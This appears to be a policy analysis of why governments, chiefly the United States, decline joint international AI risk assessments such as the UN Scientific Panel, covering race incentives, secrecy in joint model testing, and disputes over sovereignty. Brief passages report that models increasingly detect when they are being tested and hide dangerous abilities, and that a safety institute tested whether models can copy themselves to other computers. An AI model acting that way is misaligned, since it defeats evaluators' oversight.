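The paper claims that the perceived cost is rising. Its evidence includes open letters by experts in 2023, polls in which about 60% of Americans expressed worry or supported a pause, the Bletchley Declaration and the new safety institutes. The claim is plausible for the public and experts but much weaker for governments, because the paper's account ends with the institutions built by 2025 and omits the American retreat that followed. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing such systems until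 scientists agree that it is safe.

A moratorium is also a far larger commitment than an assessment, so a government could be right to reject the moratorium and still have no competitive reason to refuse a shared report.

### What a joint test can give away

Second, a state that takes part could expose sensitive information to its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. States have some reason to be secretive, because a thorough test of a frontier model can reveal at least four things.

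Taking part could reveal to rivals what a state's AI models can do. If evaluators find that a model can break into well-defended networks or help someone make a pathogen, every participating government learns that the developer's country has access to a tool that can do this. Some tests also require sensitive information. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of estimating how much damage an AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure. A realistic estimate may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival.

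A state could also reveal its elicitation methods, which are the prompts and tools evaluators use to draw out a model's full abilities. Telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A good elicitation method can therefore also be used to make a model more capable. The test itself can help a developer who wants a dangerous ability, because the developer can use the score to measure progress towards it.

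Testing a model's safeguards produces a list of methods that get around them. Until the developer fixes the weaknesses, anyone with the list can use the model for the purposes the safeguards were meant to prevent. The Canadian proposal to keep such methods from the public and share them with trusted parties works for allies but not for strategic rivals, which are by definition not trusted.

Finally, a series of dated results on unreleased models would show how far ahead a developer is. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, whether that calms a rival or spurs it on depends on the size of the gap and how decisive the race is.

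All these secrets lose some of their value once a company sells access to a model, because a foreign institute can then open an account and run many of the tests itself. A joint test mostly adds access to models before release, to versions without safeguards, and to other countries' methods. A government that does this work in classified settings at home would have the most to lose by sharing it.

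The risk of exposing secrets was small in the Network's third joint exercise, which involved no unreleased frontier models or weapons data. The American institute could have joined without sharing any secrets, so this risk doesn't explain its absence well. It may still be a very good reason to refuse an exercise that does involve such material.

### Which cooperation is safe between rivals?

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival on the technical side of AI safety:

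- The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models perform better. Training a model on human feedback is the usual example.
- It may help the rival's capabilities more than the state's own, which is the relative-gains problem in its purest form and mostly worries the leader.
- It may expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies, such as cyber defences.
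- It may give a hostile partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

They then apply these to four areas of work: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. They judge the first two easier for rivals.

Verification means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. It need not uncover anything new, because it only has to confirm what the parties have agreed to disclose. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the treaty had fixed beforehand. An inspector in a data centre may still notice the security system as well as the chips, and a partner who helps design the checking tools could build in a way to cheat. One proposal is to develop the tools in the open and pay people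 to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and shared good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They record what all sides already know, so states have little to leak and rivals have no model to tamper with. The main danger is that scientific work turns into political bargaining, because states and companies often try to shape international standards in their own favour.

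Cooperating on infrastructure and evaluation is harder, because it may involve sharing computers, access to models or elicitation methods. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against it. Rivals could test whether models give false or biased answers, which few states have secrets about, or work on the general science of testing. Early experiments also suggest that evaluators can run tests without revealing the test data.

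The authors based these ratings on judgement, not measurement, and did not weigh the benefits of cooperation against its risks. One of the 22 authors, Bengio, chairs the International AI Safety Report and has an obvious interest in finding that some cooperation is safe. Still, the reasoning is easy to check, and the authors rated joint evaluation, the Network's main activity, as one of the riskier areas.

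Scientists in rival states already cooperate a good deal. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of co-authors for American researchers. The two governments cooperated much less.

### Why secrecy cannot explain refusing a report

Bucknall and colleagues put scientific reviews, including the first version of the International AI Safety Report, in the protocol group. This makes sense because a review of published research doesn't require anyone to share a model, test set or classified file. An American official who knew something secret about a frontier model would be safest leaving it out of any comments on the draft.

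The risk of exposing sensitive information to rivals cannot explain why the United States gave up its seat on the advisory panel. American officials had commented on earlier versions, the only step at which they could have accidentally disclosed any. They withheld only the country's name, and listing it would have revealed no technical information.

Ordinary concern about relative gains doesn't explain a US refusal to back the Report either. Chinese developers can read the Report and learn just as much from it whether or not the United States backs it. The warning about rivals' capabilities hardly applies here, because a review of public papers gives each side little that it couldn't already find out.

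The remaining competitive explanation is that states fear a finding they endorse will later be used to justify restraint. If a government endorses a report that describes serious dangers, its opponents can ask why it is not acting on them.

### The fear that findings lead to restraint

The best argument for this fear begins with the events of 2023, in which Roussel and colleagues trace a quick path from expert alarm to government action. In March, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction. In October, the Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The Bletchley summit followed within weeks, and then came the institutes. A government that wanted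 to avoid new rules could reasonably see a pattern in these events, though their order does not prove that one caused the next.

The United States could also argue that signing on to a joint finding might bind it, while China might only appear to be bound. American companies work under courts, a free press and a legislature that can hold the government to its own statements. If Chinese leaders endorsed the same finding and then ignored it, fewer people would be in a position to object.

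The 2026 model illustrates how much a leading state could lose by pausing while its rival races. If the leader has an advantage of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, and luck is low, it wins 88% of the time when both sides race. Its chance falls to 62% if it pauses and the laggard races. At C = 2, pausing is in fact the leader's best choice and racing is the laggard's. A government that thinks C is much lower than its scientists, voters or allies do would have good reason to fear a document that strengthens their case.

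This argument, unlike secrecy, also explains why a state with this fear would follow the work closely but not endorse the report. A state loses nothing by reading a report and very little by commenting on a draft, but others can quote its endorsement.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the idea of a race makes both Washington and Beijing wary of limits that might restrain them more than their rival. In Abiri's account, Washington has rejected proposals for a global pause because it expects authoritarian competitors to ignore one. Beijing endorses general principles of responsible development but warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. This evidence concerns binding limits, however, and Abiri does not show that either government declined an assessment for this reason.

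Abiri replies that sacrificing safety for speed would not achieve even its own aim. The case for doing so holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer on balance.

Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that America's lead over China shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. In a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri attributes this to computing costs that fall quickly, companies that publish many of their models, and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

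The figures are weaker evidence than they look. When both countries' models approach full marks on an exam, the gap between their scores has to shrink, whatever the real difference in ability. Neither measure covers hacking or weapons, where a lead would matter most for security. Still, the figures make it hard to be confident that a few extra months would turn into lasting dominance.

Abiri gives examples of rules that sped up approvals. Britain's financial regulator let firms try out new products under supervision and cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The US drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms. But these cases show that regulators work faster when they are well run, which few people dispute. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and mentions an American banking law that added more than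 $50 billion a year to the industry's costs.

One example even suggests the opposite. To show that China regulates too, Abiri notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed a chatbot from Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, by about six months. If leads in AI last only months, that delay is serious.

The third point is the strongest. Abiri argues that fast, unregulated development spreads dangerous abilities to the adversaries a country hopes to stay ahead of, and could produce systems that nobody can control. The race models support part of this, since in all of them a disaster harms the winner and the loser alike. A lead is worth less if it comes with a substantial chance of that disaster, and how much less depends on the size of the risk. A government has to estimate that risk before it can say whether the sacrifice is worthwhile, so even a government that favors racing has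 a reason to assess it.

A simpler reason to doubt the fear is that endorsing findings has not so far bound a government, though it may embarrass one. As Abiri observes, the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration was to meet again. The United States endorsed findings about severe risks at Bletchley and again in Seoul, but President Trump still cancelled the Biden order soon after taking office in 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed.

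### How well does competition fit the record?

If rivalry with China explained American reticence, the United States, as the leader, should decline assessments that might slow it down, and China, which is behind, should welcome them. The events of February 2026 fit this quite well, since the United States gave up its seat on the Report's advisory panel and China kept its own. A Chinese official could reasonably expect any restraint the Report encouraged to fall mostly on American companies.

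Rivalry with China does not explain the whole record. In May 2024 the United States signed the Seoul statement on severe risks and China did not, and neither signed at the A Coruña summit on military AI. The United States was already competing with China for the lead, and restricting China's access to advanced chips, when it helped to found the Network. Between 2024 and 2026 the American government's behaviour changed far more than the rivalry did. Competition may give any American government a reason for caution, but it can't be the whole reason that this one pulled out.

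A government has reason to fear the findings of a risk assessment only if it suspects that the evidence is alarming or doesn't trust the people who will write the assessment. If it were confident that the risks were small, it would expect an honest assessment to confirm this, and could use the result to argue against regulation.

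## When is the objection to the body that runs the assessment?

A government may agree that somebody should assess AI but object to the body that would do it. Diplomats usually make this objection in the name of sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs without outside interference. The term covers at least three claims: that no outside body has the right to judge the state's AI systems, that a particular body has gone beyond the job its members gave it, and that other states control the body and will get the findings they want.

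A sincere government will behave differently depending on its objection to the assessing body. If it rejects all outside assessment, it should turn away its allies' testers as well as the UN's experts. If it objects to the UN's mandate, it should be willing to do the same work in another forum. If it fears that rivals control the body, it should be able to name the changes in membership, funding or procedure that would persuade it to take part.

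### The American case

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, set out the US position at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*, he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". In the UN's automatic transcript of the meeting, he then contrasts "bureaucratic management" with the "independence and sovereignty of nations". He argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

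Kratsios objected to control, which an assessment does not involve. A month earlier, the United States had also allowed the resolution creating the UN Scientific Panel to pass, so a listener could have expected the country to tolerate the Panel.

The February 2026 vote ended that expectation. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, made versions of all three claims in one statement. She invoked sovereignty and said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and, in the United Nations account, urged the organisation to return to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press also reports that she refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about the "non-transparent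 way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

Eight days later, at the Delhi summit, Kratsios put the position more broadly. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP (2026). President Trump similarly opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026. But VOA reports that he also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Trump evidently accepts that someone should monitor AI but objects to an international regulator doing it.

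The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 helps explain the suspicion. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes the plan's complaint that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". The plan also warns of growing Chinese Communist Party influence and makes countering it a policy goal. The United States could have pursued that goal by leading the international bodies from within, but CSIS reads Kratsios's speech as a decision to reduce those bodies' role.

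The worry about China has some basis. CSIS itself thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and win influence. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reports that during the UN's negotiations on digital policy, a coalition of civil society groups feared that authoritarian governments were using the talks to extend state control over the internet.

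### Is AI a special case?

Much of the American argument would apply to almost any UN body. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. In August 2025 it cast the only vote against the text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States. According to the United Nations, the US delegate said duplicated work distracted the UN from its core mission of keeping international peace and security. Lovelace made nearly the same argument about AI six months later.

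The United States also opposed a resolution on disinformation and hate speech in November 2025. *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship*, by C-Fam, an advocacy group hostile to the resolution, quotes an American diplomat who objected to "frameworks that undermine state sovereignty" and to a "centralized globalized model" for regulating AI. An American delegate could use much of the same argument on other agenda items.

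The United States still accepts some UN work on technology. In its *Explanation of vote* at the General Assembly's 80th session, it said it was "pleased to join consensus" on a resolution about the security of information technology. It also recognised the significance of the "Global Mechanism", the UN body that continues this work, and asked that the body add no "exorbitant costs".

One possible reason is that governments take part in the Mechanism. In the Security Council debate, Russia praised it for letting every country share equally in decisions. Governments have no vote on the AI Panel's findings. If that difference explains the American position, Washington's complaint is less about AI or even the UN than about experts it can't overrule. But one example is weak evidence for this.

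American resistance to a leading UN role on AI also predates Trump's second term. Lynch describes a confidential paper that the Biden administration circulated to other governments in spring 2024. The paper called any proposals for new UN panels or mechanisms "premature" and argued that existing agencies could do the work, with the UN's food agency, for example, studying AI and food security. It also warned that a scientific panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions and so prove counterproductive.

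The two administrations acted on this doubt differently. The Biden administration objected to new UN machinery but worked through other forums, helping to found the Network and signing the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It also led the negotiations on a General Assembly resolution on safe AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The Trump administration kept this objection and also stepped back from much of the work outside the UN. The American preference for other forums is therefore long-standing, and it can't explain a refusal to use them.

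When a government is leaving international bodies in general, its refusal is also weaker evidence of how it views AI, because it might have voted against the Panel even if AI alarmed it.

### Does the UN Panel overreach?

The claim that the Panel exceeds its mandate is the easiest to check, because the UN has written the mandate down. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) calls it "strictly scientific, non-political". The Panel's job is to document where scientists agree and disagree. It makes no recommendations and binds nobody. Lovelace told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, but the Panel has no power to do either.

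Tanner and colleagues report that the Global Dialogue, which she also called an overreach, can hold only one more session under its current mandate, while the Panel's mandate lasts three years. The UN may well renew both, but neither looks much like a regulator at present.

The objection makes more sense as a prediction about what will follow. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General who proposed the Panel's members, also campaigns for global AI rules. At the meeting where Kratsios spoke, Guterres presented the Panel and the Dialogue as "practical tools" for making AI safer, and then called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks". On the day of Kratsios's Delhi speech, AFP reports, Guterres said that the Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", which goes beyond reviewing the literature.

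The Group of 77 (2026), a negotiating bloc of developing countries, wants the Panel's findings to inform the Dialogue and wants "comprehensive international frameworks" for AI. An American official could reasonably conclude from this that many governments see the Panel as a first step towards regulation.

Even so, the United States could let the Panel publish, dispute any finding it thought wrong, and still vote against every rule that followed.

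The appeal to the UN's core missions is also in tension with the Panel's remit. Lovelace included international peace and security among those missions, and that clearly covers AI that helps people build biological weapons or attack power grids. Yet the remit excludes military uses, so the UN has kept the Panel away from part of the mission Washington recommends. Russia told the Security Council that it couldn't see how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate to keep the peace. If both the US and Russian objections held, it would be hard to say which UN body could study the subject as a whole.

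A government could still insist that no outsider may judge its country's systems, whatever the mandate says. This claim has more force for the United States than for most states, because nearly all frontier model developers are American, so any assessment of their models is largely an assessment of American companies. Guterres has argued the opposite in general terms, saying of AI that "no nation can fully grasp its implications on its own," according to Common Dreams.

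He is right about most countries, but the United States loses less than others by working alone because it has its own testing centre, most of the leading companies and a very large share of the computing power. It can still miss risks. The Canadian annotators, for example, found that a model looked safer than it was because it was weak at using tools in Farsi.

### Who controls the Panel?

The Associated Press names two Chinese members of the Panel. Song Haitao is a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian is a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Russia's nominee is Andrei Neznamov, an expert in AI regulation and ethics. The 40-member Panel has three members from China and Russia and two from the United States, although Washington might consider members from other countries open to authoritarian pressure too.

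Members serve in a personal capacity, but a scientist whose career depends on institutions at home may not feel free to contradict the government there. Three people can't get a finding adopted by a panel of 40 on their own, but they could more easily weaken one, because the panel looks for wording that nearly everyone can accept. Authoritarian influence would then show up as gaps in a report, which readers would find hard to spot. Anyone who fears this should want the Panel to publish its disagreements.

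Lovelace's complaint about secrecy has a partial answer. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said the UN had selected the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. From this, governments can learn who reviewed the candidates, but not why the UN chose these 40.

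People who want the Panel to succeed also have doubts about its independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel has not shown independence from either states or industry. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is hard to dismiss as an opponent of the idea.

The critics mostly point to missing information. The Panel names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It doesn't disclose the amounts or conditions, or separate money from in-kind help. It has not published declarations of its members' interests. Its secretariat sits in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda and was one of the three bodies that reviewed the candidates. Tucker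 and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture.

Tucker and colleagues also question how the Panel weighs evidence. The preliminary report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. It presents a broad consensus and notes that "no member endorses every point", but doesn't identify who disagreed about what. It gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk. Tucker and colleagues point out that this focus matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members, and that the Panel doesn't explain how it chose its priorities.

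These are good reasons to read the report carefully, but they don't support the American claim about authoritarian influence. All three governments on the list of funders are democracies and US allies. The critics say the report leans towards the concerns of prominent AI scientists, and they offer no sign that Beijing or Moscow shaped the text. If anything, their criticism suggests too much reliance on companies, most of which are American. However, the critics had only one report to judge, which the Panel wrote in about six weeks.

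The Panel could fix much of this itself. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish its method, including its threshold for consensus, along with records of its deliberations and the competing views on disputed questions. They want full declarations of interest and a standing committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict of interest. They also ask member states and the UN to pool the funding, so that no donor pays for a particular result, and to separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

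### Objecting from inside

Britain and Ukraine had doubts about the Panel too, and both supported its creation. Britain wanted published procedures and voted in favour, while Ukraine abstained over Neznamov. Both governments objected to something specific, and both objections have an obvious remedy. (Britain's complaint about the Paris statement a year earlier was different again, because it concerned the text and not the body behind it.)

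The United States objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that it might have accepted a different one. But the UN's account doesn't record any request for other members, safer funding or published disagreements. A government worried mainly about Chinese influence would have had good reason to ask for these. Lovelace apparently didn't, which is some evidence that control of the Panel was a supporting argument rather than the decisive one.

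Paraguay's vote against the Panel's members is unexplained, but Paraguay may simply have been siding with the United States. The best clue is a November 2025 vote on disinformation in which, C-Fam reports, only Argentina, Paraguay and the United States opposed a text that 169 states supported. Two votes don't establish that motive, and there is no comparable clue to why Tunisia abstained.

Even a reformed Panel would leave states divided over how much influence governments should have on it. When states negotiated its terms, developing countries wanted governments to have a channel for guiding its administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel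 on AI Input* (2025) had suggested as a compromise that an advisory council review the annual report before publication to give it more political legitimacy.

Any channel that lets the United States correct the experts could also let China correct them. A Panel that no government can steer protects the United States from Chinese interference, but also leaves it unable to stop a finding it dislikes. A state that wants to influence the findings and keep its rivals from doing so has to find a body that its rivals can't join.

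### Clubs and rival clubs

Lovelace named such an alternative when she said that the administration would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI. The main American example is Pax Silica, an initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. These groups promote AI and protect its supply chains, but they don't study its dangers. The Network is the existing group of mostly like-minded governments that studies them, and the United States missed its third joint test. An objection to the UN's mandate would be more convincing if the United States were assessing the same risks with like-minded governments.

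China objects to exclusive clubs in AI governance. At the Security Council, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS takes as a reference to American export controls, and warned against drawing ideological lines. China also said that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". After the San Francisco Declaration, Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* argued that participation in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". The newspaper is run by the Chinese state and the article is mostly about trade, so it is better evidence of Beijing's public position than of its motives.

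China has also started its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, nearly three times the Network's membership but 15% of the UN's. Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for innovation and plan to base it in Shanghai.

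An American official could object to this organisation for the same reasons China objects to the Network, since a rival proposed it, will probably host it and may well set its agenda. To show that it objects to exclusive groups in general, China would have to give other members real power over the new organisation, including the power to publish findings that embarrass China.

Russia was blunter. Its delegate told the Security Council that the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris had left out most developing countries, and that their documents could not serve as a basis for common work. He also thought Western states were over-represented on the Council itself. But Russia welcomes the UN Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. The United States and Russia thus both complain that the other side has too much influence, and each prefers forums where it expects more support.

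Most UN members have no seat on the Report's advisory panel or in the Network, so the exclusion that China and Russia describe is real, even if their complaint is self-serving.

### Living with other people's assessments

Developing countries make the same complaint but have much less power to act on it. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its data storage and processing capacity, and that the continent refused to become "a lab rat" for AI, especially in military uses. Sierra Leone's foreign minister objected that a few countries and private companies both build AI and write the rules for it.

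Neither minister singled out the testing institutes, but they are concentrated in the same way, since Kenya is the Network's only African member. The institutes that test a model choose the languages, the tasks and the kinds of harm to look for, and a country without an institute has to accept their choices. Those choices matter because, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi told the same meeting, today's leading models perform worse in many languages other than English.

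Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 a US Commerce Department directive compelled Anthropic, an American AI company, to disable two of its models worldwide. The US government reversed the suspension 18 days later, again at its own discretion. Foreign governments whose citizens used the models had no formal part in judging whether the models were too dangerous to run or safe enough to switch back on. Through this dependence, those governments had already lost sovereignty without any involvement by the UN.

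These countries mostly responded by asking for more joint assessment. Sierra Leone called for a global risk assessment of military AI. The Group of 77 told the Assembly that impartial scientific guidance would help its members achieve "technological autonomy", and regretted the call for a vote on the Panel. It insisted on national sovereignty in the same statement.

The United States and the Group of 77 both appealed to sovereignty on the same day but took opposite positions. Without a shared panel, a ministry with no testers of its own must rely on what foreign companies and governments tell it, so the panel makes it more independent. A government with its own testers may see the same panel as a competing authority. Sovereignty is therefore a reason to stay out mainly for states that already have other ways to learn about the risks.

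### Refusals outside the UN

The International AI Safety Report has no UN mandate, and the governments' nominees, including China's, can't change its text, but the United States still gave up its seat. A temporary block also stopped American companies from giving early model access to UK AISI, which belongs to one of Washington's closest allies. Fear of UN overreach can't explain either decision, and fear of authoritarian control is hardly a plausible explanation.

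The administration does not consistently apply a belief that no foreigner should judge American systems, though both decisions would fit that belief. It lifted the block in October 2026, and the United States has stayed in the Network.

Kratsios's speech to the Security Council suggests another explanation. In the passage about over-regulation, he listed "so-called existential risk" alongside social equity and "climate catastrophism" as "ideological fixations" that stand in the way of progress. CSIS interprets this as doubt that AI poses large-scale risks warranting international rules. If that is the administration's view, changing the membership, mandate or funding of an assessment would do little to bring it back, because it would still doubt that there is a serious danger to assess.

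## Do governments that decline think the risks are smaller?

Some governments do, but only for some of the risks. Donald Trump has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, but his administration has warned that AI could help people build biological and nuclear weapons. China's government writes about losing control of AI more openly than the US government does, yet it stays out of texts that might let outsiders examine its models. Britain treats the misuse of AI as a matter of national security, but it declined to sign the Paris statement of February 2025.

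### What the US government has said

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He added that this did not mean dropping every safety concern, and he accused foreign adversaries of using AI for surveillance and censorship. Vance was arguing about priorities and gave no estimate of how dangerous the technology is.

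The White House was more specific in its AI Action Plan that July. It warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It acknowledged that researchers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models. The plan calls for research on controlling AI systems, but mainly to make them dependable enough for defence and other uses where lives are at stake.

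President Trump's own remarks vary a good deal. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes a phone call the same day in which Trump assured an audience of technology executives that "the robots will not be taking over". A week later, in a post that appears in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), he called such fears more of a hoax than climate change, but also promised to be careful and said that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to".

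1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* reports that by mid-October Trump was telling a rally in Arizona that AI could sometimes become "too 'super'" and that people had to keep an eye on it. In Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good", apart from the "bad elements" that he wanted to manage carefully. Accounts differ on whether he then opposed "globalist" regulation, as VOA reports, or "robust" regulation, as Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports. Only opposition to "globalist" regulation would leave room for strict American rules.

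In September, Trump gave two reasons for his disbelief. First, he wrote that the people now worried about AI had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. He named none of them, and a bad climate forecast is little evidence about software. Second, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever asked for regulation that would bankrupt them.

Vance had suggested in Paris that big companies ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors. This conflicts with the argument that regulation would ruin those companies. If it would ruin them, a simple explanation for their request is that their leaders believe their own warnings. If it would protect them, they risk little by issuing the warnings, which therefore deserve less weight. Either way, the companies' motives don't establish how dangerous AI is.

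### What China and Britain have said

In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee under the country's internet regulator published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The non-binding document covers dangers including false content, job losses, and AI that helps people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers the possibility that future systems will escape human control, and makes preventing this one of its guiding principles.

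Xi Jinping has spoken in similar terms. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In April 2025 he told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities.

"Human control", however, can mean either that humans make the decisions or that AI systems obey them. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, VOA reports, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Xi and Trump had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Both agreements concern the first meaning. A government can insist on human involvement in these decisions even if it has never doubted that an AI system would obey orders.

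The Chinese government does not accept every warning about AI either. The New Republic reports that Trump, in his September posts, cited China's recent dismissal of Silicon Valley's calls for safeguards as a sign that America was losing ground.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris statement. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This shortened the list of risks, but ministers did not say that the remaining ones had become less serious. In practice, the institute continued to work on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results that the renamed institute published in 2025 on whether AI models could perform the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers.

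### Which danger, how likely and how soon?

These governments are partly talking about different dangers. The table lists four and shows how a remedy for one can make another worse.

| Danger | Who stresses it | Possible remedy | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | China, in its framework | Slower development | A rival catches up |
| People misuse AI for attacks or crime | US, Britain, China | Restricted access to models | Poorer countries go without |
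| A rival gets ahead | US | Faster development | Less time for testing |
| A country is left without the technology | India and many other developing countries | Openly released models | Developers can't stop misuse |

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates a developer's ability to limit the misuse of an openly released model as "almost none". Anyone with a copy can retrain the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

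A government can think one danger is small and another is very large. Trump thinks there is little danger that AI will take over, but he wrote in September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which implies that coming second is very dangerous. Asking whether he thinks "the risks" are small combines these two beliefs, which both push his policy in the same direction.

None of the official statements above gives a probability. "Hoax" presumably means close to zero, but "some bad elements" is compatible with almost any figure. Two officials could both call misuse a serious risk without realizing that one means a 1% chance of disaster and the other means 20%.

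They may also disagree about when the risks will arrive. The White House placed its weapons and hacking risks in the near future, whereas the Chinese framework treats escape from human control as a problem of later systems. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Suppose a system can complete tasks that take a programmer eight hours. If the trend held, its successors would be able to complete 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, after 17 months at the faster rate or 30 months at the slower one. A minister who expects the slower rate could reasonably defer the matter to next year's budget.

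### The ranking in Geneva

Tanner and colleagues report that the six-month consultation before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to make capacity-building their top priority. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The ranking measures what people want the UN to work on, not how dangerous they think AI is, so it doesn't show that governments worry less about the risks than everyone else does. A government may be very worried and still ask for capacity first because it has nobody who can test a model. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the United Nations report, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

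Capacity-building also overlaps with safety. The UN Panel suggests that countries could build capacity by founding AI safety institutes and lending technical specialists to regulators. In his foreword to the International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister wrote that safety, for India and the Global South, depends on inclusion and on institutions being ready. For other governments, capacity may mean only data centres and jobs, and the ranking doesn't separate the two meanings.

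The people in the sample chose to write to the UN about AI, so they are probably more worried about it than the average citizen. Tanner and colleagues also give no breakdown by country, so the result can't show where the United States or China stood.

Most UN members voted for the Panel's experts, and no state had opposed the Panel's creation. If governments as a group still rank safety below capacity-building, then a state can join an assessment without putting safety first. This weakens the explanation that states decline because they give safety a lower priority. Something else must separate many of the states that join from the few that decline.

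### What the two scientific reports agree on

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's preliminary report both describe AI that is improving quickly but unevenly. They find that criminals already use it, including for scams, non-consensual sexual imagery and cyberattacks. They also find that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Both judge that existing methods of managing the risks are inadequate.

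This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if two separate groups had reached it. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other. Two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Report, and the Panel cites the Report as evidence for several of its claims.

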